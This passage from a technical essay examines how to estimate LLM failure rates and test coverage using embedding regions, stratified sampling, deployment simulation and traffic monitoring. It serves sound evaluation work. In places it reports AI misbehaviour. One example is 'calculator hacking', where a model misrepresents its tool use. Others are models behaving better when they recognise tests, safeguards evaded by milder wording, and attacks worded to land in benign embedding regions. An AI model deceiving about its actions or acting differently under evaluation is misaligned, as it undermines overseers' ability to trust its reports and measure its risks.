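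The size of the effect among real users is uncertain. Truong and colleagues warn that the personas don't represent how real groups write, and a language model's portrayal of someone without a high-school education may be a caricature. The check for missing information also relied on a language model, so some rewrites may have been harder to answer for reasons other than style. Still, the experiment shows that prompts with the same information can have different failure rates.

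Truong and colleagues cite earlier work in which models' safeguards also varied with the wording of a request. A model may refuse a bluntly worded request but answer a milder version, even though an encoder places both in the same region. If every test in that region uses obviously sinister words, a perfect refusal rate is little evidence that the model will refuse harmful requests worded more mildly.

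The homogeneity test is also hardest to run on serious safety failures, because they are rare. If the model fails on one prompt in 10,000, a held-out set of 1,000 prompts will usually contain no failures, so the team can't compare failure rates within a region. The team could study a more common failure with a similar cause, but would have to argue that the two failures follow the same pattern.

It takes less work to rewrite each test in several styles and compare the results. If a region's failure rate changes little between styles, the team has some evidence that wording doesn't matter much there. If it changes a lot, the team needs to know how users word their prompts in that region.

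### Building groups from failures

We could also take failures into account when first defining regions. Domino (Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues, 2022) does this for image classifiers, which can have high average accuracy and still fail on a recognisable group of images. It clusters images by their embeddings, their correct labels and the classifier's predictions together, so the images in a group tend to look alike and produce similar errors. It then describes the group in words. In tests, Domino found 36% of 1,235 known problem groups.

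A group is only useful to a tester who can recognise what its members have in common. In 2023, Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues showed 15 people groups of images from two grouping methods and asked where they thought a model did badly. The groups helped somewhat compared with a simple baseline, but participants still struggled to form hypotheses about the model's weak points. A group title such as "complex medical questions" could similarly leave a tester unsure which prompts to write.

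Searching for regions with many failures also turns up false alarms. Suppose the model fails on 10% of prompts in each of 200 regions, and each region has 20 tests. In about two of those regions, the model will fail at least six tests by chance, a measured failure rate of 30% or more. The team should write new tests for any region that looks bad before concluding that the model does worse there.

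### Embeddings that reflect behaviour

One possible remedy is to embed prompts by averaging the tested model's internal activations. If the model treats two formats differently, it must represent the difference somewhere, while a separate encoder may have discarded it. Sparse-autoencoder concepts rely on the same idea. But the model may also represent many differences that don't affect its answers, and averaging may dilute the ones that do. Seegmiller and Preum used embeddings of this kind, and the shift they measured still didn't account for the losses between user groups. The team would also have to rebuild its regions for each new model, so it couldn't easily compare coverage between versions.

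Another option is to train the embeddings on graded answers. *JE-IRT* gives each question a vector whose direction represents the abilities that the question requires and whose length represents its difficulty. Each model also has a vector. The predicted probability of a correct answer is

σ(length of the model's vector along the question's direction − length of the question's vector),

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) turns any number into a probability. If the question's vector is (0.6, 0.8) and the model's is (3, 1), the model's length in that direction is 2.6 and the question's length is 1, so the probability is σ(1.6), or about 83%.

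These embeddings predicted right and wrong answers better than all five methods in Yao and colleagues' comparison. They also grouped questions differently from the MMLU exam's 57 official subjects. When Yao and colleagues sorted the exam's questions into 57 clusters, only 35–37% of the questions belonged to their cluster's most common subject. One virology question, for example, lay close to the arithmetic questions because it required calculating a disease's prevalence from population figures. Grouping it with arithmetic makes sense if a model gets the question wrong because it can't do the calculation.

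Training takes many graded answers, but adding a model later takes fewer. With 10% of the usual data for a new model, the predictions were within half a point of those from training on all the models together. The predictions were less accurate on benchmarks that Yao and colleagues had left out of training, and much less accurate on some. Embeddings trained on known failures may therefore be least reliable on new kinds of prompt.

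More training may also bring only modest gains. Lu and colleagues used ten times as much data and larger encoders, which they retrained on models' correct and incorrect answers. Accuracy across eight routers rose by an average of 1.24 points. They suggest that further progress may require looking at the start of each model's reply. This could help a router, but regions that depend on replies no longer describe inputs alone.

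### Adding named attributes

The simplest remedy is to keep the regions and add attributes that the encoder tends to discard, such as language, format and writing style. But dividing every region by every attribute leaves few tests for each combination. With 50 regions, four languages and three formats, there are 600 combinations, so 1,000 tests would provide fewer than two for each on average.

A statistical model can share data between the combinations. It gives each region a baseline failure rate and assumes that an attribute multiplies the odds of failure by the same factor everywhere. If writing in Georgian doubles the odds, a 10% failure rate in English becomes about 18% in Georgian, and 40% becomes about 57%. This requires estimating 55 numbers instead of 600: 50 for the regions, three for the languages other than English and two for the formats other than the standard one.

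The assumption can fail because writing a prompt in Georgian may affect the failure rate a great deal for wordplay and hardly at all for arithmetic. The team can check by comparing predicted and actual failure rates on held-out prompts for the combinations with the most traffic, and test a combination separately if the two rates differ. The team should keep an attribute only if it improves the predictions, since each one makes the definition of the input range harder to maintain.

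## Estimating failure rates with regions and without them

A team that has regions, traffic shares and graded tests can combine them to estimate how often the model fails in use. Let F_k be the number of failed tests among the t_k tests in region C_k. The stratified estimate takes the weighted sum w_1 r_1 + … + w_K r_K and replaces each unknown failure rate r_k with the measured one:

stratified estimate = w_1 F_1/t_1 + … + w_K F_K/t_K.

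Suppose the team with 1,000 tests in four regions grades them and finds 11 failures:

| Region | Traffic share | Tests | Failures | Measured rate | Contribution to the overall rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C_1 | 50% | 600 | 3 | 0.5% | 0.25 points |
| C_2 | 30% | 300 | 3 | 1% | 0.30 points |
| C_3 | 15% | 100 | 5 | 5% | 0.75 points |
| C_4 | 5% | 0 | – | unknown | 0 to 5 points |

The raw failure rate is 11/1,000, or 1.1%. After weighting by traffic, the three tested regions alone contribute 1.3 points, because C_3, where the model does worst, has 15% of the traffic but only 10% of the tests. C_4, which has the other 5% of traffic, is untested. The model could fail on none of its prompts or all of them, so the overall rate is between 1.3% and 6.3%, before allowing for chance. A team could instead drop C_4 and divide by the remaining 95% of traffic, which gives 1.4%, but this assumes the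 model does as well on the untested prompts as on the tested ones.

The standard error of the 1.3 points is about 0.4 points, calculated as the square root of the sum of w_k² r_k(1 − r_k)/t_k over the tested regions. C_3 accounts for two-thirds of the variance but gets only a tenth of the tests. The allocation that minimizes the standard error makes t_k proportional to w_k √(r_k(1 − r_k)), which here means 361, 305 and 334 tests and a standard error of 0.31 points. To use this rule, the team needs rough estimates of the failure rates beforehand, for example from a small pilot.

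### Bias inside a region

Weighting by traffic share corrects the mix of regions but not the mix of prompts inside each one. Let r_k^Q be the model's failure rate on prompts in C_k that come from the test distribution Q. The tests measure r_k^Q, whereas users experience r_k, so the stratified estimate is wrong on average by

bias = w_1(r_1^Q − r_1) + … + w_K(r_K^Q − r_K).

If a region contains two kinds of prompt, the difference in each bracket is a product:

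(one kind's share of the tests − its share of traffic) × (its failure rate − the other kind's).

In the dosage region from the previous section, half the questions concern toddlers. The model fails on 35% of those and 5% of the questions about adults, so its true failure rate in the region is 20%. If only 10% of the tests concern toddlers, the team measures 8%, a bias of (10% − 50%) × 30 points = −12 points.

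The bias disappears if either factor is zero. In a homogeneous region, any tests give the right failure rate on average. Tests drawn at random from a region's traffic also give the right rate on average, even if the region isn't homogeneous. Drawing tests from logs is usually much easier than establishing homogeneity, so a team with logs should draw its tests at random from them.

In the four-region example, when the team splits C_1 into ten cells, four of them have no tests. Suppose one of these four has 5% of traffic, and the model fails on 20% of prompts there and on 0.5% in the other nine cells. C_1 then contributes 0.45 × 0.5 + 0.05 × 20 = 1.2 points instead of the estimated 0.25, and the three tested regions together contribute about 2.3 points instead of 1.3. Another thousand tests in the six tested cells would shrink the margin of error but would not correct the estimate.

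The finer regions show that four cells of C_1 and all of C_4, which together receive 25% of traffic, have no tests. The tested regions contribute 1.2 percentage points to the overall failure rate, so that rate could be anywhere from 1.2% to 26.2%. The narrower range of 1.3% to 6.3% depended on assuming that tests in one part of C_1 represented the rest.

### The cost of a bound for every region

Some teams want to claim that the model fails on less than 1% of prompts in *every* region. If a region's true failure rate is 1%, the chance of passing all n independent tests is 0.99^n, which first falls below 5% at n = 299. A team that sees no failures in 299 tests of a region can therefore say with 95% confidence that the region's failure rate is below 1%.

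For 1,000 regions, this takes 299,000 tests. But each bound has up to a 5% chance of being wrong, so if the true rate were just above 1% in every region, about 50 regions would pass by luck. To keep the chance of even one wrong bound below 5%, the team can allow each region only a 0.005% chance of error. That takes 986 tests per region, or 986,000 in all.

*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur's preprint on safety benchmarks, gives the number of tests for lower rates as well. The last two columns extend it to 1,000 regions:

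| Rate to rule out | Tests for one region | 1,000 regions, each bound at 95% | 1,000 regions, all bounds jointly at 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 299 | 299,000 | 986,000 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 3.0 million | 9.9 million |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | 30 million | 99 million |

These are the minimum numbers of tests, and they are enough only if the model passes every one. A model that fails on 0.5% of a region's prompts meets the 1% standard but has only a 22% chance of passing 299 tests in a row. If it fails once, the team needs 473 tests in that region to reach the same bound.

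Existing benchmarks are far smaller. Of the eight evaluation suites that Kaur examined, seven have at least 299 prompts. The largest has 2,100, which is too few to rule out a failure rate of 0.1% even for traffic as a whole. A model that produces harmful output on 0.1% of prompts would still have a 59% chance of a perfect score on the 520 prompts in AdvBench. A perfect score is also weak evidence that a new version has halved that rate, because a model that still fails at 0.1% is 77% as likely to get one as a model that fails at 0.05%.

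Bounding the overall failure rate takes far fewer prompts than bounding the rate in every region. If a team draws 299 prompts at random from all its traffic and the model fails on none, the team can be 95% confident that the overall failure rate is below 1%, however many regions there are. But the model could still fail often in a small region. If questions about insulin pumps make up 0.5% of traffic, the model could get every one of them wrong and still meet the 1% limit, and 22% of random samples of 299 prompts would contain no insulin pump question at all.

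### When tests are related

The calculations so far treat the tests as independent. In practice, writers often produce several tests from one template, and a model that fails on one version is more likely to fail on the others. The usual correction is the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (g − 1)ρ,

where g is the average number of tests per template and ρ is the correlation between the results of two tests from the same template. Dividing the number of tests by the design effect gives an effective number. With g = 10 and ρ = 0.1, the design effect is 1.9, so 299 tests are worth about 157 independent ones. With g = 25, it is 3.4 and they are worth 88.

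The design effect describes how the variance of an average grows, and Kaur warns against putting the effective number into the exact formula for a confidence bound. A beta-binomial model is better, because it gives each template its own failure rate, which varies around the overall rate. For g = 10 and ρ = 0.1, ruling out a failure rate of 1% takes 299 × 1.9 ≈ 568 tests according to the design effect, but 430 according to the beta-binomial model. Both figures are well above 299 and depend on ρ, which a team can't estimate from a run without failures. It would have to take ρ from earlier models or assume a high value.

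Repeated replies to the same prompt are related too. In its model card for Claude 2, Anthropic reported a harmful response to 4 of 328 prompts. Kaur calculates a 95% interval of 0.33% to 3.09% for the rate per prompt. But Anthropic sampled five replies to each prompt and didn't say how many of the 1,640 replies were harmful, so readers can't work out the rate per reply, which is closer to what users experience. Messages are also related when an expert attacks a model with a hundred of them and adapts each one to the last reply. The whole exchange counts as one trial, and repeating it means starting again with a different expert or a fresh attempt.

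### The dispute over subdomains

Software testers have argued since the 1970s about whether dividing the inputs helps. One textbook from that decade called random testing probably the poorest method of all, while another recommended it for a program's final test.

Duran and Ntafos (1984), in *An Evaluation of Random Testing*, compared the two approaches by simulation. They measured the chance that a set of tests finds at least one failure, which is

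1 − (1 − r)^n

for n random tests of a program with failure rate r, and

1 − (1 − r_1)^t_1 × … × (1 − r_K)^t_K

for t_k tests in each subdomain. To their surprise, dividing the inputs helped only slightly. In one of their cases, 32 random tests did as well as one test in each of 25 subdomains.

A small example shows why. Suppose a program has two equally common kinds of input and fails on 2% of one kind and never on the other. The team has 100 tests:

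| Allocation | Chance of finding a failure |
|---|---|
| 90 tests on the reliable kind, 10 on the faulty kind | 18% |
| 100 random tests | 63.4% |
| 50 tests on each kind | 63.6% |
| 10 tests on the reliable kind, 90 on the faulty kind | 84% |

Dividing the tests evenly among the kinds of prompts gains almost nothing over random testing. Testing the faulty kind more or less often makes a large difference, but the team can only do that on purpose if it suspects where the faults are.

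Hamlet and Taylor (1990), in *Partition Testing Does Not Inspire Confidence*, varied the simulations in many ways and found that dividing the inputs had a clear advantage only when some subdomains had high failure rates and random tests seldom reached them. They therefore recommended "suspicion testing", which concentrates on parts of a program that are likely to be wrong, such as code by the least experienced programmer or code that changed late in the project.

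They also found that homogeneity mattered little. Making the faulty subdomains much less uniform reduced the method's effectiveness by at most 22%. Homogeneity is still important for a coverage claim, because the simulated testers draw at random within each subdomain and so sample even a mixed one fairly, while a team that writes its own tests may not.

Hamlet and Taylor distinguish between looking for failures and gaining confidence that a program will work in use. Unusual inputs are good for finding failures, but only tests that resemble normal use can show how often the program will fail. They calculate that it takes about 4.6 million successful tests to be 99% confident that the failure rate is below one in a million. One successful test in each of 100 subdomains only bounds the failure rate at about 1 in 25, however well the team chose the subdomains.

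They also call partition testing a "divide and founder" strategy, because a given level of assurance for the whole program requires a higher level for each part. In the calculation for 1,000 regions, the joint claim likewise more than triples the number of tests per region. But the argument applies to claims about every region at once, and a team that wants only the overall rate can pool its results.

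For pooled results, dividing the inputs into subdomains can be guaranteed to find faults at least as well as random testing. Weyuker and Jeng (1991), in *Analyzing partition testing strategies*, showed that this holds when the subdomains are equal in size and get equal numbers of tests. Chen, Tse and Yu (2001), in *Proportional sampling strategy*, review the later proof that it holds whenever each subdomain's number of tests is proportional to its size, and that no other allocation guarantees it for every program.

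The proof that proportional allocation is safe is short if we use traffic share as the measure of size. With t_k = w_k n, the chance that all the tests miss the faults is

((1 − r_1)^w_1 × … × (1 − r_K)^w_K)^n.

The expression in the outer brackets is a weighted geometric mean of the success rates. It can't exceed their weighted arithmetic mean, 1 − r, so the chance of a miss is at most (1 − r)^n, which is the chance for random tests. So 299 tests allocated in proportion to traffic, with no failures, also bound the overall failure rate at 1%.

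In the four-region example, proportional allocation means 500, 300, 150 and 50 tests. The team ran no tests in C_4, so even a perfect score would have given no information about 5% of traffic. With 1,000 regions and 299 tests, exact proportions are impossible. For such cases, Chen and colleagues describe a rule that gives every subdomain one test, then gives each further test to the subdomain with the fewest tests for its size. But the rule needs at least as many tests as subdomains.

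The gains from proportional allocation are usually modest. Chen and colleagues report an experiment on published programs with planted errors. Running one test in each of several equal subdomains, a version of proportional allocation, beat random testing by 7.5% on average and 27% at most. When estimating a failure rate, the gain depends on how much the rate differs between regions. In the earlier example with poems and dosage questions, the regions explained 8.3% of the variation in outcomes. Proportional sampling removes that part of the variance, which has the same effect as running about 9% more tests.

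*A Statistical Assessment of Some Software Testing Strategies* (1998) argues that some earlier conclusions about the inefficiency of subdomains were incorrect. *On the Efficiency of Automated Testing* models an ideal systematic method, which tests each error-based subdomain exactly once, and examines how much analysis the method can require before random testing becomes more efficient. Clustering 100,000 conversations costs under $50 by the estimate for Clio, so the effort of analysis is a weak objection to learned regions. Grading the extra tests needed for region-by-region claims costs far more.

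### A reliability model built on cells

Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers*, applied the same weighted sum to neural networks. They divide the input space into small cells, estimate how often inputs fall in each cell and how often the classifier is wrong there, multiply the two and add up the results. They demonstrate the method on a square of points that belong to two classes:

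1. They find the smallest distance between two points of different classes, 0.004013, and make the cells slightly smaller, with sides of 0.004. This gives 250 × 250 = 62,500 cells, and they assume that all the points in a cell have the same correct label.
2. They estimate each cell's weight from the data with a smoothing method, which spreads every data point over the area around it.
3. They label each cell from the data points inside it. For an empty cell, they take a vote among the classifier's own predictions, on the assumption that it does better than chance there.
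4. They draw random points in each cell and count how often the classifier gives the wrong label. If a cell contains data points of both classes, they set its failure rate to 100%.

The method also gives a margin of error. If the estimates of a cell's weight and failure rate have means w and r and variances V_w and V_r, and all the estimates are independent, the cell adds

r²V_w + w²V_r + V_w V_r

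to the variance of the total. The upper 95% bound is the estimated failure rate plus 1.64 times the square root of the total variance.

This formula lets a team include the uncertainty in its traffic shares. In the four-region example, estimating the shares from a sample of 10,000 prompts would leave the standard error at 0.4 points, because nearly all the uncertainty comes from the small number of failures. But the independence assumption is doubtful for the cells that Zhao and colleagues use. Their smoothing method spreads each data point over many cells, so the weights of neighbouring cells are too high or too low together. Ignoring this correlation makes the margin of error too small.

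Estimating failure rates by region is harder for language models than for image classifiers. A small enough cell of images has one correct label, so a computer can generate and grade any number of tests. But a region of prompts has no single correct answer, and a random point in embedding space doesn't correspond to any text. The number of cells also grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. With 250 divisions per dimension, three dimensions give 15.6 million cells, and embeddings have hundreds of dimensions.

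Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that scale and a shortage of labelled data are serious problems for their method. They also assume that the data is a random sample of real use, but note that this assumption often fails because developers collect balanced training data. Their treatment of empty cells gives reason to be cautious about coverage claims, because the classifier helps decide what counts as correct in cells where the team has no evidence.

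### Replaying real conversations

A team with logs can avoid regions altogether. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe how OpenAI does this with a method called deployment simulation:

1. Draw messages at random from users' recent conversations with the current model, and keep each conversation up to that point.
2. Have the new model write the next reply.
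3. Search the replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has listed yet.
4. Grade the replies for each known kind. The share of replies with a given fault is the forecast for the new model.
5. After release, grade real replies in the same way and compare.

Because the prompts are a random sample of traffic, each kind of prompt appears roughly as often as it does in traffic, so the team doesn't need to know each kind's share. The forecast can still be wrong if users send the new model different prompts, or if the simulation differs from the real product.

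Williams and colleagues tested the method on four models in the GPT-5 series, using about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. They tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour, including disallowed sexual content and lying about tool use. The sample excluded business customers, API traffic, the programming tool Codex, conversations with attachments, and users who hadn't allowed OpenAI to use their data.

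They compared the forecasts with OpenAI's "Challenging Prompts", real prompts on which earlier models had misbehaved. A fault's true rate changed by at least a factor of 1.5 between models in only 13 cases. The simulation predicted the direction of change correctly in 12 of them (92%) and the challenging prompts in 7 (54%). Three of the challenging prompts' six misses concerned extremist content. No model failed on any of those prompts, so they couldn't show a change in either direction. Without those three cases, the scores are 9 and 7 out of 10, a smaller difference.

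The simulation also gives a rate directly. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), a summary of the work, reports a median error of a factor of 1.5. For a true rate of 10 in 100,000, that means a forecast of 15 or about 7. The largest errors were roughly ten times as big.

For GPT-5.4, Williams and colleagues compared the simulation with a much simpler forecast, which assumed that each fault would stay as common as it had been with GPT-5.2. The simulation did better on 11 of the 20 faults, but its average score was no better (p = 0.66). It did better on 8 of the 11 faults whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, and on only 3 of the other 9. This is some evidence for the simulation, because a forecast is most useful when something changes, but nobody knows before release which faults will change.

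The largest miss was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched for something. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the true rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Assuming no change would have given 11.0, about a third of the true rate.

To find the cause, Williams and colleagues used GPT-5.4 to replay its own conversations. The prompts came from the right period, so any remaining error came from differences between the simulation and the real product, such as how tools behaved. These differences explained most of the largest errors. With a perfect simulation, changes in users' prompts would have caused errors of at most a factor of about 2.5. Replacing random samples with regions would therefore not have reduced the largest errors.

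Unlike many written tests, the simulation can reveal faults that nobody thought to test for, and its replayed conversations rarely look like tests. The search in step 3 would have found calculator hacking before the release of GPT-5.1, where it first appeared, though this was a retrospective check on one fairly common fault. When Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to spot evaluations, it identified at least 98.9% of traditional ones, but it labelled only about 5% of real conversations and about 5% of simulated ones as evaluations. If a model behaves better when it recognises a test, the failure rates from traditional evaluations will be too low in every region.

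### Replaying other people's conversations

Outside researchers don't have OpenAI's logs, so Williams and colleagues also replayed 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024. The average error was a factor of 2.44 with WildChat, compared with 1.75 with OpenAI's logs. When they used the WildChat results to predict which of two models would do better on a given fault, they were right 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

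Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, added two older models to the comparison and found that 95% of the forecasts were within a factor of about 11 of the true rate. Forecasts this accurate can separate faults that occur once in a thousand replies from those that occur once in a million, but they can't show whether a fault's rate has doubled. The errors were about 37 times as large for six faults that mostly arise when a model uses tools or carries out long tasks, which WildChat users rarely asked for.

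Regions could improve such forecasts. If a developer published the share of its traffic in each of a fixed set of regions, outsiders could measure the failure rate in each region on WildChat and weight the rates by those shares. This would correct the forecast if WildChat has, say, too much fiction and too little programming. It wouldn't help with long tasks that use tools, since WildChat has too few of them to measure a rate. It also wouldn't remove the bias from differences within a region, such as people wording their requests differently in 2023.

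### When regions add something

A team that can replay recent traffic has little reason to use regions to estimate the overall rate of a common failure. Regions are more useful when the team already has tests that don't match traffic, as in the four-region example, or wants to know about one region in particular. Measuring rates by region also makes it easy to update the estimate without new tests when the mix of traffic changes, but only if the failure rate within each region stays the same. If C_3 grows from 15% to 30% of traffic and C_1 shrinks from 50% to 35%, the tested regions' contribution rises from 1.3 to about 2.0 points.

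The strongest reason to use regions is to estimate the rates of rare failures. OpenAI says its simulation can't be expected to measure faults that occur less than once in 200,000 messages, and recommends using it alongside red-teaming. A fault that occurs once in ten million conversations has less than a 10% chance of appearing at all in a million replays. For such cases, Williams and colleagues suggest stratified sampling, which means replaying more of the conversations where failures are likely and then correcting the estimate for the oversampling.

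Suppose a fault occurs in 1 reply in 100,000, and every case comes from a region with 1% of traffic, where the rate is 1 in 1,000. A random sample of 100,000 replays would contain one case on average and often none. If the team instead takes half its replays from that region, it will find about 50 cases. Weighting by traffic share gives 0.01 × 50/50,000, which is the correct overall rate of 1 in 100,000. The standard error is about 14% of that rate.

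But the team has to know which region to sample, the condition Hamlet and Taylor identified for programs in 1990. The other 50,000 replays represent 99% of traffic, and finding no cases among them rules out only rates above about 6 in 100,000. That limit is six times the rate the team has just measured, and a random sample of 100,000 would have about halved it. Oversampling a suspected region gives a good estimate of the failures there but leaves fewer tests to find failures that nobody suspected.

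## Writing and maintaining a coverage claim

A team with defined regions of embedding space, graded tests and a sample of traffic can make three kinds of coverage claim, each of which needs more evidence than the one before. It can claim that its tests fall in regions that receive a stated share of traffic, that its test set covers more traffic than another test set does, or that the model's failure rate in use is below a stated figure.

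### Three claims of rising strength

A claim about where the tests fall is the easiest to support, because it doesn't depend on how the model performed. For the team with 1,000 tests in four regions, it could read:

> "In a random sample of 10,000 consumer text prompts from September 2026, 95% fell in regions with at least 100 tests when we used four regions, and 75% did when we used 13."

The coverage claim assumes that the sample was random and that tests and users' prompts went through the same steps before clustering. The team can check the claim by repeating the calculation with a second sample and new clustering runs, and counting the prompts that stay covered every time. A much lower figure from another sample or an equally reasonable encoder would refute the claim. The claim doesn't extend to business customers, so anyone who quotes the figure has to keep the word "consumer".

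A comparison between two test sets requires the same regions, minimum and traffic sample for both. The sets should also be about the same size, since a larger set tends to cover more. Errors that affect both sets equally cancel out, but the order can still depend on the settings. Suppose a rival set also has 1,000 tests, with 60 in each of the ten cells of C_1 and 400 in C_2. With a minimum of 50 tests and four regions, the team's set covers 95% of traffic and the rival covers 80%. With 13 regions, the team's set covers 75% and the rival still covers 80%. A reversal like this defeats the claim, so the team should check several settings before it writes:

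> "At all 12 settings we fixed in advance, our set covered more of the traffic sample than set B, which has the same number of tests."

A claim about the failure rate is the one most readers want. In the four-region example, the tested regions contribute 1.3 points to the failure rate, chance adds a margin of about 0.65 points, and the untested region could add 5. The team could therefore write:

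> "We estimate with 95% confidence that the model fails on less than 7% of consumer text prompts like those of September 2026, counting every prompt in the untested region as a failure."

This rests on four further assumptions:

- The tests in each region are a random draw from its traffic, or the model fails about equally often on all the prompts there.
- The grading rule identifies the failures that matter.
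- The tests ran under the same conditions as the product, including its tools.
- Users will keep sending similar prompts in similar proportions.

Before release, the team can check these assumptions by predicting failures on a held-out sample of users' prompts. After release, it can grade a random sample of real replies. The claim fails if some kind of prompt within a region has a high failure rate and few tests. For example, if people wrote the tests in C_1 by hand, the team can't ignore the four cells there that have no tests, and the limit rises from 7% to more than 26%.

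A coverage claim should separate what the team observed from what it infers. Yu and colleagues recommend calling benchmark results an "observed frequency" or "empirical rate" instead of a probability. Of the 210 safety benchmarks they reviewed, only 72 state which risks they leave out. A coverage claim should also list the users, languages and types of input missing from the sample.

### How an author can raise the figure

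The person who writes the claim usually also chooses the encoder, K and the minimum number of tests. In the earlier example, changing only K and the minimum moved the coverage of the same 1,000 tests from 95% to zero. Readers have a harder time questioning the encoder because few know what coverage a typical one would give. Suppose a team tries 20 combinations of encoder and K, and the coverage figures average 75% with a standard deviation of 4 points. If the figures are independent and roughly follow a bell curve, the highest of the 20 will average about 82%. Each combination may be defensible, but readers who see only the highest figure can't tell that the team tried the others.

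Some methods raise coverage even when the settings stay fixed. A hundred near-copies of one question in C_4 would raise it to 100%. Removing "junk" prompts from the traffic sample would do the same if most of the junk is in C_4.

The team can prevent much of this by settling its choices before it places any tests. It should write down the sampling period, the text to embed, the encoder, K, the minimum and the rules for excluding prompts, and give a dated copy to someone outside the team. The team can derive the minimum from the failure rate it wants to rule out.

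Even if the team fixes its clustering settings in advance, it should also report coverage at a range of settings and highlight the lowest figure, because it may already have tried several settings on last month's traffic. Once the tests are final, an assessor can add a setting of their own, and the team can no longer tune the test set to it.

*Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl et al., 2024) describes a similar problem with the choice of tasks. The template is for a developer arguing that its model can't help cyberattackers much. A low score supports that argument, so evaluators may have an incentive to pick tasks the model does badly on. Goemans and colleagues suggest that outsiders validate the selection or that evaluators follow a task standard. A shared standard for encoders and values of K would address the same problem in coverage claims.

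### Watching the traffic

Users change what they send, so a coverage claim based on September's traffic becomes less reliable over time. When Seegmiller and Preum read 30 pairs of WildChat prompts from different dates, the later prompts tended to be longer and to give more explicit instructions about format. The sample is small, but it suggests a change that a pipeline like Clio's could miss, because its two-sentence summaries omit most formatting instructions.

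To detect changes in traffic, the team has to measure it the same way each time. It should save copies of the encoder, the region centres and any model that writes summaries. If another company hosts the encoder and updates it, all the embeddings may shift, and the team could mistake this for a change in traffic.

Gupta, Rastegarpanah and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Distributional Shifts in Text*, described an early monitoring system based on regions. It runs k-means on a baseline sample, freezes the centres and assigns each later text to the nearest one. It then calculates the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the baseline and later distributions of texts across the clusters. They tested it by changing the mix of categories in newsgroup posts and online comments, and by comparing Amazon food reviews from different years. Sensitivity rose with the number of clusters but levelled off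 between 6 and 10. Most of the changes they simulated involved broad categories such as science or religion, which may be why so few clusters were enough. Detecting a rise in questions about toddlers' doses would probably take many more clusters.

The researchers also describe a company that used the system to monitor a design platform's search bar. The baseline was 500,000 queries, and the system checked another 1.3 million over two and a half months. Divergence from the baseline rose in the fifth week and stayed high. Most of the increase came from one cluster of gibberish and non-English queries, because the company had changed how it processed them. No one could have identified that cause from the divergence alone, which is a good reason to use regions that people can inspect. But most of the researchers worked for Fiddler AI, which sells the monitoring system, and they don't report how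 often it raised false alarms.

Because the system has no distance limit, it can miss new kinds of prompt. Suppose recipe requests replace half of the birthday poem requests and fall in the same region. Each region's share of prompts stays the same, so the divergence is zero.

A distance limit fills this gap. The team could set it so that 1% of baseline prompts are further than the limit from every centre. The team would then expect about 100 of 10,000 new prompts to exceed the limit, and would rarely see more than 130 by chance. If 250 exceed it, the team should read them.

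Frequent checks also produce false alarms. A daily check with a 5% false-alarm rate has a 79% chance of raising at least one in a month, even if nothing has changed. *SHIFT-JEV* (2026), a system for language models that choose between listed options, avoids this by limiting the false-alarm rate over the whole stream of inputs. In simulations, it raises an alarm on at most 5% of streams with no shift. It measures each input's distance to its nearest neighbours in a reference pool instead of to a region centre, so it can also detect an input in an empty area between known ones.

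Changes in traffic with similar divergence from the old shares can affect the failure rate very differently. If 15% of traffic moves from C_1 to C_2, the divergence is 0.020 and the tested regions' contribution to the failure rate rises from 1.3 to about 1.4 points. If the same traffic moves to C_3 instead, the divergence is 0.028 and the contribution rises to about 2.0 points. The team should therefore recalculate coverage and the failure rate with the new shares instead of relying on divergence.

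This calculation assumes that the failure rate within each region hasn't changed. *Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels* (2025) describes D3M, a method meant to detect harmful changes without graded answers. D3M samples several plausible sets of predictions from a classifier and raises an alarm if they can disagree unusually often. Its guarantee depends on assumptions about the shift and the correct labels, and it is uncertain how well the method would work for free text.

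Automated use can also distort traffic shares. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026) searched WildChat-4.8M, a larger version of WildChat, for long openings shared by at least 100 conversations, such as one that sets up a character for a chat group in an online game. Conversations with these templates make up 39% of the collection, and the ten most common templates account for over 15%. Their use rose sharply after September 2024. Such prompts are real traffic and belong in the failure rate, but a team can count accounts as well as prompts to see whether a region grew because of many new users or one script.

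The claim should state when the team will withdraw or revise it. If the uncovered region C_4 grows from 5% to 20% of traffic, coverage falls from 95% to 80% even though the tests haven't changed. When many prompts lie beyond the distance limit, the team needs new regions. It can report coverage under both the old and new partitions for a month, so that readers don't mistake the effect of new boundaries for a change in the tests.

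### Comparing the distance limit with a car's ODD monitor

A distance limit identifies prompts unlike those in the team's sample, much as a self-driving car detects that it has left its operational design domain (ODD). When a prompt exceeds the limit, the assistant could ask what the user means, add a warning or pass the conversation to a person.

Refusing to answer makes sense mainly for narrow products. *Shh, don't say that! Domain Certification in LLMs* (2025) advises developers to sort content into three groups: what the product should discuss, what needs active safeguards, and everything else. For a medical assistant, medical questions belong in the first group and advice on tax fraud in the second. A general assistant has no target domain, and users would reasonably object if it refused to provide a lasagne recipe.

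Distance also predicts risk less reliably than rain does, because a model may answer a distant prompt easily but fail on a nearby one, such as the question about a toddler's dose.

The comparison is even weaker for long conversations and tasks. Every message can lie close to a region centre even if the conversation as a whole is unlike anything in the tests. When a model works alone for hours, one ordinary prompt can lead to many actions. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes limited internal use of a model trained for long tasks. Staff saw new kinds of failure that existing pre-deployment evaluations had missed, and OpenAI paused access. Before restoring limited access, it built new evaluations and began monitoring whole trajectories instead of single steps.

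Tools add text that users didn't write. The prompt "Summarise this page" has the same embedding whatever the page contains, unless the team embeds the page too. A tool can also behave differently in tests and in the product, as happened in the deployment simulation by Williams and colleagues.

Attackers can deliberately word a request so that it falls near the centre of an ordinary region of embedding space. *OffTopicEval* (2025) tests narrow assistants with off-topic requests that superficially resemble the ones they should answer.

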